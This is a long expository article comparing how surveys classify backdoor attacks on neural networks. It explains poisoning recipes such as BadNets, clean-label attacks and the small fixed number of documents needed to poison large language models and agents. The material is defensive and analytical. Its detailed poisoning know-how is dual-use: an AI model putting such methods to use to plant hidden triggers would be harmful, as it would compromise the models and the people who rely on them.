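# Data poisoning versus direct model modification as the first division in classifications of backdoor attacks

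## What a backdoor is and where it can be inserted

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or concept, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the network does something an attacker chose in advance; otherwise, it does its ordinary job about as well as a network with no backdoor. Many authors call this a "trojan", though usage is loose. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a trojan in its glossary as a malicious modification of a model, but also allows the word as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", which is the trigger.

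*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) dates the surge in backdoor research to 2017. Nearly all of this research concerns backdoors that researchers planted themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, states that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, but that this does not guarantee they won't appear in the future. The programme therefore had to create its own examples, 19,264 trained models, roughly half of which contain a trojan.

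### A digit classifier with a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so the trigger would never appear by accident. In one version of the attack, they wanted the network to classify any digit with the trigger as the next digit up, for example a 3 as a 4. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the wrong labels, added them to the training set, and trained a standard network on it.

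An honestly trained network misread 0.50% of the ordinary test images, and the backdoored network misread 0.48%. When Gu and colleagues added the trigger to the test images, the backdoored network gave the digit they wanted for all but 0.56% of them.

Those figures correspond to the two measures that the whole literature uses. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 99.52%. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 99.44%. In symbols, let F(x) be the model's answer to input x, y the correct answer, t(x) the same input with the trigger added, and g(y) the answer the attacker wants. Then:

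- clean accuracy = the share of test inputs for which F(x) = y
- attack success rate = the share of test inputs for which F(t(x)) = g(y)

In the digit example, g(y) is y + 1. More often, g is a constant, so every input with the trigger gets the same label. Gao and colleagues consider a backdoor successful if it has a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor. They also explain that ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images contain no triggers and so never activate it.

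The same applies beyond image models. A language model's trigger might be a phrase, and its hidden behaviour might be writing insecure code. Measuring the attack success rate then requires someone to decide which outputs count as insecure, so the rate is more subjective than it is for digit classification.

Two other attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. In an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the finished model unchanged and computes a small change to an input to fool it. That change depends on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely because the attack builds a response to it into the model. Conventional data poisoning, as Gao and colleagues describe it, aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, which its owner is likely to notice.

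The TrojAI teams found that models learn false shortcuts even when nobody has tampered with them, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Because nobody inserted them, they fall outside a classification based on how backdoors are inserted.

### How a model is made

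Somebody first collects data, such as photographs, web pages or records of past decisions, then cleans it and, for many tasks, labels it. Somebody chooses an architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that turns an input into an output. The architecture contains many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this many times. Many steps involve chance, such as setting the starting values of the weights and ordering the examples, and the computer generates this randomness from a number called the random seed. Afterwards somebody may train the model further for a particular purpose, somebody releases it, and somebody deploys it, which usually means compressing it, translating it into machine code and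 running it on particular hardware.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treat training as a function. Its inputs are an ordered dataset, a bundle of settings that covers everything from the choice of model to the random seeds, and a remainder of hardware noise that nobody can remove. Its output is the final weights. An attacker can tamper with the items in the bundle separately, so it helps to unpack them:

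θ = Train(A, θ₀, D, C, s, ε)

model = (A, θ)

Here θ is the finished set of weights, A the architecture, θ₀ the weights that training starts from, D the data in the order the program reads it, C the training code with its settings, s the seed and ε the hardware noise. The second line matters as much as the first because a model needs both its architecture and its weights to compute anything.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the whole process and marks 24 points at which an attacker could insert a backdoor, from the original data to the operating system of the machine that runs the model. Fewer than half of these points fall under one of the terms above. The rest come after training, when the weights are compressed, the model is compiled, and it is run on particular software, hardware and inputs.

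| Where | What it is | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| D | Training examples, their labels and their order | Add, alter or relabel examples; interfere with cleaning or preprocessing; change the order |
| A | Layers and operations | Build in a component that reacts to the trigger |
| θ₀ | Starting weights | Provide weights that already carry a backdoor |
| C | Training program, libraries and settings | Alter the loss calculation or a library it relies on |
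| s | Seed and random number generator | Replace the generator or choose the seed |
| θ | Finished weights | Edit them after training |
| After release | Compression, compiler, runtime, operating system, hardware | Insert the backdoor while preparing or running the model |

An attacker can manipulate D without adding bad examples. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack that takes over the program that draws the training batches and only reorders the data. NIST lists the random number generator among the pieces of source code an attacker might modify. An attacker who tampers with shared code does not need to see the training data or the architecture. Gao and colleagues rate this as the route with the weakest assumptions and potentially the most victims.

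After a backdoor is inserted, someone still has to put the trigger into an input while the model is in use, for example by editing a file or sticking a note on a road sign. NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This description seems slightly too narrow, because training data is only one of several places in the table where a backdoor can be inserted, but all of them require the later step of adding the trigger.

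### Pretrained models, fine-tuning and adapters

Very few people supply every term of the formula themselves. A pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained on a large, general dataset for others to use or build on. Fine-tuning means continuing that training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, so the finished weights θ of the first run become the starting weights θ₀ of the second. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for a task while the pretrained weights stay fixed. People often share adapters as separate files, so what they share may be neither a dataset nor a complete model.

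The starting point for training affects a trojaned model's weights. In its early rounds, TrojAI trained small image classifiers from scratch, each from a different random seed, and their weights differed greatly. Later the programme put trojans into pretrained models by further training, which changed the weights only a little. Reese and colleagues note that this made detection somewhat easier, especially for methods that look for anomalies in the weights.

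### Who does what

Four roles recur in the literature. A data contributor, such as a photographer who posts pictures online, provides training examples, knowingly or not. A trainer runs the training program. A supplier trains or alters a model and gives it to others. A downstream user receives the model and uses it, perhaps after fine-tuning it.

One party may hold several of these roles. A company that gathers its own data, trains a model and builds it into its own product holds every role except supplier. A cloud platform that trains a model on a customer's data is trainer and supplier, while the customer is both data contributor and downstream user. A hobbyist who downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result starts as a downstream user and ends as a supplier. In a survey of backdoor learning, Li and colleagues base three scenarios on such arrangements: using outside data, an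 outside training platform or an outside model. The attacker has more control in each scenario than in the one before.

A role can also be divided among people in a single organisation. Reese and colleagues review insider threats, including a press account of an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. Nobody alleged a backdoor, but the intern could have inserted one, because the intern's employer was the trainer and the intern had access to C.

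Work on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software, separates the roles more finely. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three points of entry. In the first, the attacker poses as a data provider and gives a developer poisoned records of an agent at work, which the developer then uses for fine-tuning. In the second, the base model already has a backdoor before the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, the attacker exploits the way developers often collect training records, which is to let a "teacher" model perform tasks. The attacker plants the trigger in the teacher's environment, and the teacher produces poisoned records when it encounters the trigger, so the attacker changes D without giving anyone data.

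A downstream user usually sees very little of this. Someone who downloads a model receives only A and θ, and someone who uses it through a web service receives neither. Users must take the supplier's word about the data, the code and the seed, and that is hard to check. Choi and colleagues point out that re-running the training would take as much computation as the original run and, because of the hardware noise, would still not reproduce exactly the same weights. Faking an account of a training run can take little effort, since a dishonest trainer could simply declare that training began at the finished weights. Their paper offers ways to catch many such forgeries, but only if the supplier discloses the training data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights.

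### The division in its simplest form

Cerreta and Costa (2026) write in *Everyone's a little bit racist* that known backdoor strategies typically rely on either poisoning the training dataset or directly manipulating the model's weights or architecture.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data D, and someone else unwittingly produces the backdoor by running Train. A clear example is an outsider adding doctored photographs to a public dataset. In direct model modification, the attacker changes the weights θ or the architecture A without training the model on poisoned examples. A supplier who edits some of the values in a file of trained weights is clearly doing this.

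The sources use different criteria to divide attacks. Cerreta and Costa sort them by what the attacker alters. NIST sorts them by what the attacker controls, which is either part of the training data or the model and its parameters. Both criteria give the same classification for the stranger with the doctored photographs. They give different ones for a company that trains a model on poisoned data and then sells it, because the company altered the data but controlled everything.

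Whether backdoor attacks divide cleanly into data poisoning and direct model modification depends on how many fit neither category. The loss calculation, the seed, the starting weights and the compiler are neither the dataset nor, strictly, the finished model, and researchers have demonstrated attacks at several of these points. Even standard examples can be hard to classify. Cerreta and Costa cite *BadNets* as a canonical case of dataset poisoning, but its attacker is a malicious trainer. It is also unclear how much the two routes differ in the models they produce. If both can produce the same weights, the division describes only a model's history.

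Defenders can search D for suspicious examples only if they hold it, and those who have downloaded only A and θ do not. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from outside and see little or none of the training data. These organisations would benefit considerably from a division that helped them decide what to look for in the weights. A division that only identifies who should have been watching, and at what stage, is more useful to people earlier in the supply chain.

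## What surveys put at the top of their classifications

Surveys of backdoor attacks differ in their first division. Some start with the two routes Cerreta and Costa describe, poisoning the training data or manipulating the model directly. Others start with who controls the training, the arrangement through which the attacker reaches the victim, or how much of the model the attacker retrains.

Ten works show the range. Five are surveys: the review by Gao and colleagues; Li, Jiang and colleagues' *Backdoor Learning* (2020); Guo, Tondi and Barni's *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021); Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues' *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025); and Zhao, Jia and colleagues' *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025). Two are benchmarks, which let researchers compare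 attacks and defences under the same conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues' *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers image classifiers, and BackdoorLLM, which Reese and colleagues describe, covers language models. Two are reports from US government bodies: NIST's 2025 report and the TrojAI final report. The tenth, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), presents a new attack but includes a table comparing kinds of backdoor. The sample is not exhaustive, and only the TrojAI report dates from 2026.

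| Work | Year | First division | Where direct weight changes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 2020 | Attacker changes data, model or code | Changing the model |
| Gao and colleagues | 2020 | Six attack surfaces: code poisoning, outsourcing, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, post-deployment | Post-deployment if the model is already in use; otherwise outsourcing or pretrained models |
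| Li and colleagues | 2020 | Poisoning-based or non-poisoning-based | Non-poisoning-based, under "weights-oriented" |
| Guo and colleagues | 2021 | Full or partial control of training | Left out as less common |
| BackdoorLLM | 2024 | Data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state steering, chain-of-thought attacks | Weight poisoning |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Data poisoning or "training controllable" | No category |
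| Abbasi and colleagues | 2025 | Several axes; the first has dataset poisoning, model modification and inference-time injection | Model modification |
| NIST | 2025 | Control of part of the training data, or of the model and its parameters | Control of the model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | Full-parameter fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, no fine-tuning | Full-parameter fine-tuning |
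| Reese and colleagues | 2026 | Data, weights, architecture | Weights |

In collaborative learning, several parties train one model together, each on its own data. Hidden-state steering alters a language model's internal activations while the model runs. A chain-of-thought attack puts a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates only a small number, such as those in an adapter.

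Three of the ten works, those by Li and colleagues, NIST, and Reese and colleagues, first divide attacks into data poisoning and direct model modification. Reese and colleagues have three headings, but these match Cerreta and Costa's two if one merges weights with architecture. Three more works have both headings but add others at the same level: Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add code, BackdoorLLM adds steering and prompts, and Abbasi and colleagues add inference-time injection. The remaining four start with something else. Counting the works with added headings, six of the ten use the division, or five of nine without Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose paper is not a survey. The claim that most surveys use the division is therefore true only if those works count, and then barely.

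The division was not an established convention when Li and colleagues adopted it. They contrasted their scheme with concurrent papers that classified attacks "simply by the adversary capabilities". Zhao and colleagues mention in their introduction that existing attacks can be divided into data-poisoning and weight-poisoning, but they organise their survey by fine-tuning method because attacks on language models become much harder to carry out as the number of parameters to fine-tune grows.

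Some authors narrow the subject before classifying attacks. Guo and colleagues mention that an attacker may change the weights after training, but say they will not consider such cases. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cover only "training-time white-box" attacks, where "white-box" usually means that the attacker has access to the model's internals. Wu and colleagues do not exclude direct weight changes, but none of the 20 attacks in their benchmark uses them. They list 12 under "data poisoning", seven under "training controllable" and one under both.

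### Three questions behind the classifications

The categories in the table do not match because they are based on different criteria. Most of them answer one of three questions: what the attacker changed, who ran the training, or what the victim received. The training formula, θ = Train(A, θ₀, D, C, s, ε), helps make each question exact.

"What the attacker changed" lists the terms the attacker altered directly. This is D for a doctored dataset, C for an altered training program, and A for an altered architecture. Every attack that works through training also alters the finished weights θ, so θ counts as changed only if the attacker altered it after Train produced it. Data poisoning and direct weight changes are therefore different answers, even if they lead to similar weights.

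"Who ran the training" means the party that executed Train, which may be the attacker, the victim, a third party, or several of them together in collaborative learning. Many models go through more than one training run, so the phrase refers to the run in which the backdoor appeared or, if the attacker edited the weights directly, the last run before the edit.

"What the victim received" means the object through which the backdoor, or the cause of it, reached the victim. It may be a dataset, training code, a complete model, an adapter, or access to a model through a web service. If the attacker alters a model that the victim is already running, the victim receives nothing.

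| Example | What the attacker changed | Who ran the training | What the victim received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger adds doctored photographs to a public dataset | D | The victim | A dataset |
| A cloud platform adds poisoned examples to a customer's data | D | The attacker | A model |
| Someone downloads an honest model, edits the weights and uploads it again | θ | A third party | A model |
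| A contributor alters the loss calculation in a shared library | C | The victim | Training code |
| A program on the same server flips bits in a running model's weights | θ | The victim or a supplier | Nothing |

No column in this table determines another. The stranger and the cloud platform both changed D, but the stranger's victim has the poisoned photographs, while the platform's customer has only a model. That customer is in much the same position as someone who downloaded the edited model, although the platform changed D and the other attacker edited the model.

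Li and colleagues and Reese and colleagues sort attacks mainly by what the attacker changed. Guo and colleagues sort them by who trained the model. An attacker who trains the model has full control, and anyone else who interferes with training has partial control. Wu and colleagues use a similar division, based on how much the attacker can do. Their data-poisoning attacker can manipulate only the training data, while their training-controllable attacker can manipulate both the data and the training process, so attacks in the second category may also involve poisoned data.

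The other schemes mix the questions. Three of the six surfaces in Gao and colleagues' scheme (outsourcing, pretrained models and data collection) describe how something gets from the attacker to the victim, which is close to what the victim received. Code poisoning describes what the attacker changed, and post-deployment describes when they changed it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare kinds of backdoor by the attacker's access to the model: "change data", "change model" or "change code". These labels name what the attacker changed, but "change model" also depends partly on who ran the training, because it covers attackers who control the training and can see the resulting model as well as those who modify a model directly.

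Abbasi and colleagues call their first axis the injection stage and label model modification "post-training". Yet they include in this category published image encoders that acquired their backdoors through training. Those encoders resemble an edited model in that the victim receives a finished file. Their third stage, inference-time injection, fits the axis even less well. All backdoor attacks involve a trigger at inference, so this alone cannot distinguish one way of inserting a backdoor from another, and some of the attacks they list there need no earlier access to the model's training.

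Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by how much of the model the attacker has to retrain, a criterion that doesn't correspond to any of the three questions. It roughly tracks how much computation an attack needs, which helps in estimating who has the resources for one. But the scheme oddly places BadEdit, an attack that directly changes a small number of weights, under full-parameter fine-tuning.

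Totals cannot be compared across surveys because their categories differ. Li and colleagues classify one attack as poisoning-based, though they note that it needs control of the training loss. Wu and colleagues classify the same attack as training controllable. "Data poisoning" in the benchmark is therefore narrower than "poisoning-based" in the survey, so the benchmark's 12 out of 20 cannot be used to check Li and colleagues' claim about how common poisoning is.

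### Why authors start with data or model

Data poisoning and direct model modification require different access, which is one reason to separate them. Reese and colleagues observe that an attacker who can reach the weights can attack them directly instead of poisoning the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that an attacker cannot realistically poison data that an operator trusts, produces in-house or makes hard to alter, such as training images from secure cameras. An operator with such data can worry less about poisoned examples and more about the model and the code.

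The access an attacker needs varies about as much within data poisoning and within direct model modification as it does between them. One attacker who poisons data needs only a place to post doctored photographs, while the full-control attacker described by Guo and colleagues can also choose the labels, the loss function and the training settings. Among attackers who modify the model directly, one who edits the model file must have the file. The bit-flipping attacker in the review by Gao and colleagues only needs to run a program on the same server as the victim and exploit rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that lets one program disturb another program's data. If access is the reason for the division, it would be simpler to sort attacks by access, as Guo and colleagues do.

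However, sorting by access can put one method in several categories. Li and colleagues note that the *BadNets* method works in all three of their scenarios, from outside data to outside models, so a scheme based on access would have to list it three times or pick one scenario arbitrarily. A scheme based on what the attacker changed can list it once, because the method always involves changing D. This seems a better argument for starting with data or model than the one about access, at least for a survey whose purpose is to explain how attacks work.

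The literature's focus on poisoning gives authors a second reason to put it in its own chapter. Li and colleagues call poisoning the training samples the most straightforward and widely adopted method. Abbasi and colleagues describe dataset poisoning as the most intensively studied injection stage in computer vision, and Reese and colleagues say it is the most common method of inserting backdoors in the attack literature.

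Li and colleagues were also able to fit the poisoning attacks on image classifiers into a single formula. The attacker wants a trigger t and weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p

R_s is one minus the clean accuracy and R_b is one minus the attack success rate, both measured here on training examples. R_p is the share of poisoned examples that a person or a program would detect. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first. The original *BadNets* attack corresponds to a fixed trigger, λ₂ = 0, and λ₁ equal to the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With λ₂ at 0, the attacker does not try to hide the trigger from people who look at the images. If λ₂ is infinite, no poisoned example may be detectable, and the formula describes attacks whose poisoned images stay within a fixed small distance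 of the originals.

Li and colleagues unite the poisoning attacks under this formula but describe the non-poisoning attacks one at a time, without a shared formula. The first two terms would suit the non-poisoning attacks just as well, since someone who edits weights also wants the model to be right on ordinary inputs and to give the chosen output when the trigger is present. The formula is specific to poisoning in that it computes R_b and R_p on a subset of the training data, where somebody might notice the poisoned examples.

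The non-poisoning category is the larger difficulty because it is defined only by what the attacker does not do. Li and colleagues define non-poisoning attacks as those that insert backdoors "not directly based on data poisoning during the training process". Their examples include flipping bits in memory, making small changes throughout the weights, attaching a separately trained module, and replacing part of the network. These attacks need different access and leave different traces. Any new attack that does not poison data also falls into this category. A backdoor inserted by a compiler, as in *ImpNet*, would count even though the attacker edits neither the weights nor the architecture that the developer wrote.

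One level down, Li and colleagues do define their categories by what is attacked, separating attacks on weights from attacks on structure. Reese and colleagues move those two categories to the top and so avoid a leftover category, but they have no obvious place for attacks on the compiler, the loss calculation or the random number generator. Categories defined by what is attacked will miss some attacks, and a leftover category covers those without describing them in much detail. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's third category, code, is one way to miss fewer attacks.

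The number of papers on each route is also weak evidence of what attackers do. The TrojAI teams know of no hidden triggers in the wild, so nobody can say which route real attackers prefer. The imbalance in papers may partly sustain itself. Guo and colleagues left out direct weight changes because they were less common. Wu and colleagues chose attacks that were representative and easy to implement and reproduce, and none of the attacks they chose changes weights directly. They then ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence at five poisoning rates, a setting that direct weight changes do not have. A defence could therefore do well on the whole benchmark without anyone having tested it on a model with directly edited weights.

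The most practical reason for the division is that it helps defenders choose defences. Abbasi and colleagues arrange defences along the same axes as attacks to show which defences plausibly counter which attacks. They recommend cleaning the data to counter dataset poisoning. For model modification, they recommend keeping records of where a model came from, auditing its parameters and checking the integrity of the hardware. This matching works well for a company that trains its own model on photographs from the internet.

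Dividing attacks first into data poisoning and direct model modification works much less well for a company that buys a model from someone who trained it on poisoned data, because it suggests cleaning data that the buyer does not hold. A defender can inspect only what the victim received, which is why Li and colleagues arrange their table of attacker and defender capacities by scenario. In their preliminaries, Abbasi and colleagues list the defender's access as a separate axis, including whether the defender can inspect the training data or only the model. They would not need this axis if the injection stage determined the defender's access.

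Gao and colleagues note that offline inspection cannot prevent an attack on a deployed model's weights, because the weights were still clean when inspected. Editing a model file before delivery and flipping bits in the model after deployment are both direct model modification, but a buyer who inspects the model on delivery could find only the first.

### How TrojAI regroups the routes

Near the start of the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues sort backdoor attacks into three categories: data poisoning, weight poisoning and architecture backdoors. They sort by injection mechanism, which they say determines where in the pipeline the compromise occurs. Later, after describing how the programme built its test models, they use a different division. They write that all the trojans discussed so far are modifications in "weight space", which an attacker can make either by training on poisoned data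 or by manipulating the weights after training.

Weight space is the set of all values that the weights of a given architecture could take, and each model with that architecture is one point in it. Poisoning the data makes training arrive at a different point, while editing the weights moves the model after training. Neither changes the architecture, so comparing the model's layers and operations with those of a clean model would show no difference. An architecture backdoor changes the layers or operations, which also changes what the weights do.

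Reese and colleagues set architecture backdoors aside because they consider them easier to discover in the setting TrojAI assumed, where an organisation acquires a model from outside and checks it. Most models use well-known published architectures, so a supplier would have to justify any departure from the standard design, and the buyer can verify the network definition fairly easily on delivery. The programme aimed to study the trojans that are hardest to find, which are in the weight values. A buyer usually has no published correct values to compare the weights with, at least for a model that the supplier trained from scratch.

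This reasoning assumes that the buyer receives the architecture and recognises it. It does not help the user of a web service, and it helps less with a custom design that has no published version. Reese and colleagues also call architecture backdoors "highly insidious" in their opening overview, which fits poorly with the later judgement that they are more readily discoverable. The later judgement comes with an argument and is reasonable for the buyers TrojAI had in mind, but it does not show that architecture backdoors are easy to find in general.

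The two groupings divide the same three categories differently. Cerreta and Costa group weights and architecture together, separate from data, while TrojAI's later grouping puts poisoned data and edited weights together, separate from architecture. The first grouping is based on what the attacker did, which suits someone deciding whether to protect a dataset or a stored model. The second is based on where the backdoor is in the finished model, which suits someone who has only that model and has to examine its weights whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights directly.

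## Data poisoning: the attacker who never touches the model

In the pure case of data poisoning, the attacker chooses some of the training examples and an honest trainer does everything else. If D_b is the set of clean examples and D_p the set of poisoned ones, then:

θ = Train(A, θ₀, D_b ∪ D_p, C, s, ε)

The attacker chooses only D_p, and the trainer supplies the other terms without knowing about the trigger. The stranger with the doctored photographs fits this definition, but the cloud platform that poisons its customer's data does not.

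Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, draws the line differently. Kaneko calls training poisoning-based if the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs enters only through the labels of the training examples, while the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers are independent of that rule. This excludes attacks that craft training inputs to differ from the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. The definition restricts how the rule enters training but doesn't require an honest party who could notice the attack, so even an attacker who runs the training, such as the cloud platform, could qualify.

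### The attacker's problem and the trainer's

Guo and colleagues write the honest trainer's objective as a sum over clean examples plus a sum over poisoned ones:

θ* = the θ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ L(f_θ(x̃), ỹ)

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for input x, L is the loss function, and the tildes mark poisoned inputs and their labels. Both sums use the same L, which the trainer would have used anyway. The trainer sees a single dataset and has no reason to split the sum in two.

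The attacker wants to choose D_p so that θ* has a high attack success rate and normal clean accuracy. But θ* is the solution to the trainer's minimisation problem, so the attacker's optimisation problem has the trainer's nested inside it. Solving the outer problem exactly would mean retraining the model for each candidate set of poisoned examples, using the trainer's architecture, clean data and settings, all of which an outsider usually lacks.

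Simple attacks skip the outer problem and rely on a recipe that works for many training runs. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried the *BadNets* recipe on three kinds of classifier that are not deep networks. They took 8,000 training images, put a small white square in the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and relabelled those images as one target class. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points. When they instead gave 20% of the digits random wrong labels and no trigger, one classifier's accuracy fell by 7 points.

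Poisoning recipes are less dependable when the trainer's process is long and private. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of language models that a simulated developer then turned into agents that run commands on a computer. Their attacker did not know the conversation format the developer would use. With the same number of poisoned tokens, documents that imitated conversations in other formats gave an attack success rate of 3.2% in the largest model, while documents that stated the same rule in ordinary prose gave 92.7%.

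### How a network learns the trigger from a few examples

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned:

α = |D_p| / (|D_p| + |D_b|)

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker takes 500 photographs from classes other than "bird", adds a small yellow square to each, and labels them all "bird". The poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1%. Guo and colleagues also define a rate within each class. The "bird" class now has 5,500 images, so its rate is 500/5,500, or about 9.1%. Someone who checks 100 random images from the whole dataset has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, but would almost certainly see several among 100 random images from the "bird" class.

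One per cent is enough because the examples that the network gets wrong influence training the most. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 1% for a dog with a yellow square, the loss is 4.6. If it gives the right label a probability of 95% for a clean image, the loss is 0.05, so the poisoned image adds about 90 times as much to the total. The network could memorise all 500 poisoned images one by one, but a strong response to the yellow square, which no clean image has, lowers the loss on all of them at once. The clean images keep the network from labelling every dog a bird.

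Those clean images also help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found with a small digit classifier in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained it on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and were labelled 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch worked on those other digits only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the quantity of data does not explain the increase.

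In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network could learn to associate the label 7 with either. Training on clean 0s to 4s as well taught the network that those digits alone do not mean 7, which left the patch as the cue. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean images, but the clean images helped the backdoor work on other digits.

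### Changed labels and clean labels

The yellow-square attack is changed-label poisoning, because the attacker chooses the label of each poisoned example. In clean-label poisoning, the honest trainer labels the data, so the attacker can alter only the inputs. The attacker might add the yellow square to 500 of the 5,000 real bird photographs, which keep the correct label "bird". The overall poisoning rate is still 1%.

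A person inspecting the data would flag a dog labelled "bird" even if they knew nothing about backdoors, because the label is visibly wrong. A bird with a yellow square is correctly labelled "bird", so correcting wrong labels does not remove it, and the inspector would have to notice that the same square keeps appearing in one class.

This concealment makes the backdoor harder to implant. As Clarke and colleagues explain, a network can fit a correctly labelled bird from its natural features and ignore the square. They cite a 2019 attack that weakened the natural features so that the network relied more on the trigger. The altered images may look odd, though, which again gives an inspector something to find.

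Training text for language models often has no separate label. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, so whatever follows the trigger in a document serves as the label. An inspector can easily spot gibberish after a trigger phrase, but an ordinary-looking sentence that states a false rule is harder to catch.

Clarke and colleagues made poisoned examples that were even harder to recognise. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word or an answer that an inspector could have identified as wrong. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German. The method worked because both copies started from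 the same weights, which limits who could use it.

### Poisoned documents needed as models grow

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of a language model's training data. Larger models would then have been harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and for the two smaller sizes also tried half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

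Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, producing rises above 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The outcome stayed about the same even though the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest model.

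They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data.

The poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. If the attack had required 0.1% of the 13-billion-weight model's data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, instead of 250. The rate is still useful to an inspector, because it indicates how much text they would have to read to find a poisoned passage. In this case, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. A larger dataset gives the inspector more to read without requiring much more work from the attacker.

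Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model in which the count also matters more than the rate. The strength of the learned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model. If a = 50 and c = 1,500 (illustrative values), then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The formula is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data.

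Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, developed a separate theory of how strong the trigger has to be by solving a very small network exactly. If the network cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the required trigger strength grows as the inverse square root of the poisoned share, so a share 100 times smaller needs a trigger 10 times stronger. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger. This makes the result of Souly and colleagues less surprising, but the theory does not predict that result, because even the adaptive network needs a somewhat stronger trigger as the share falls.

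### How constant the number is

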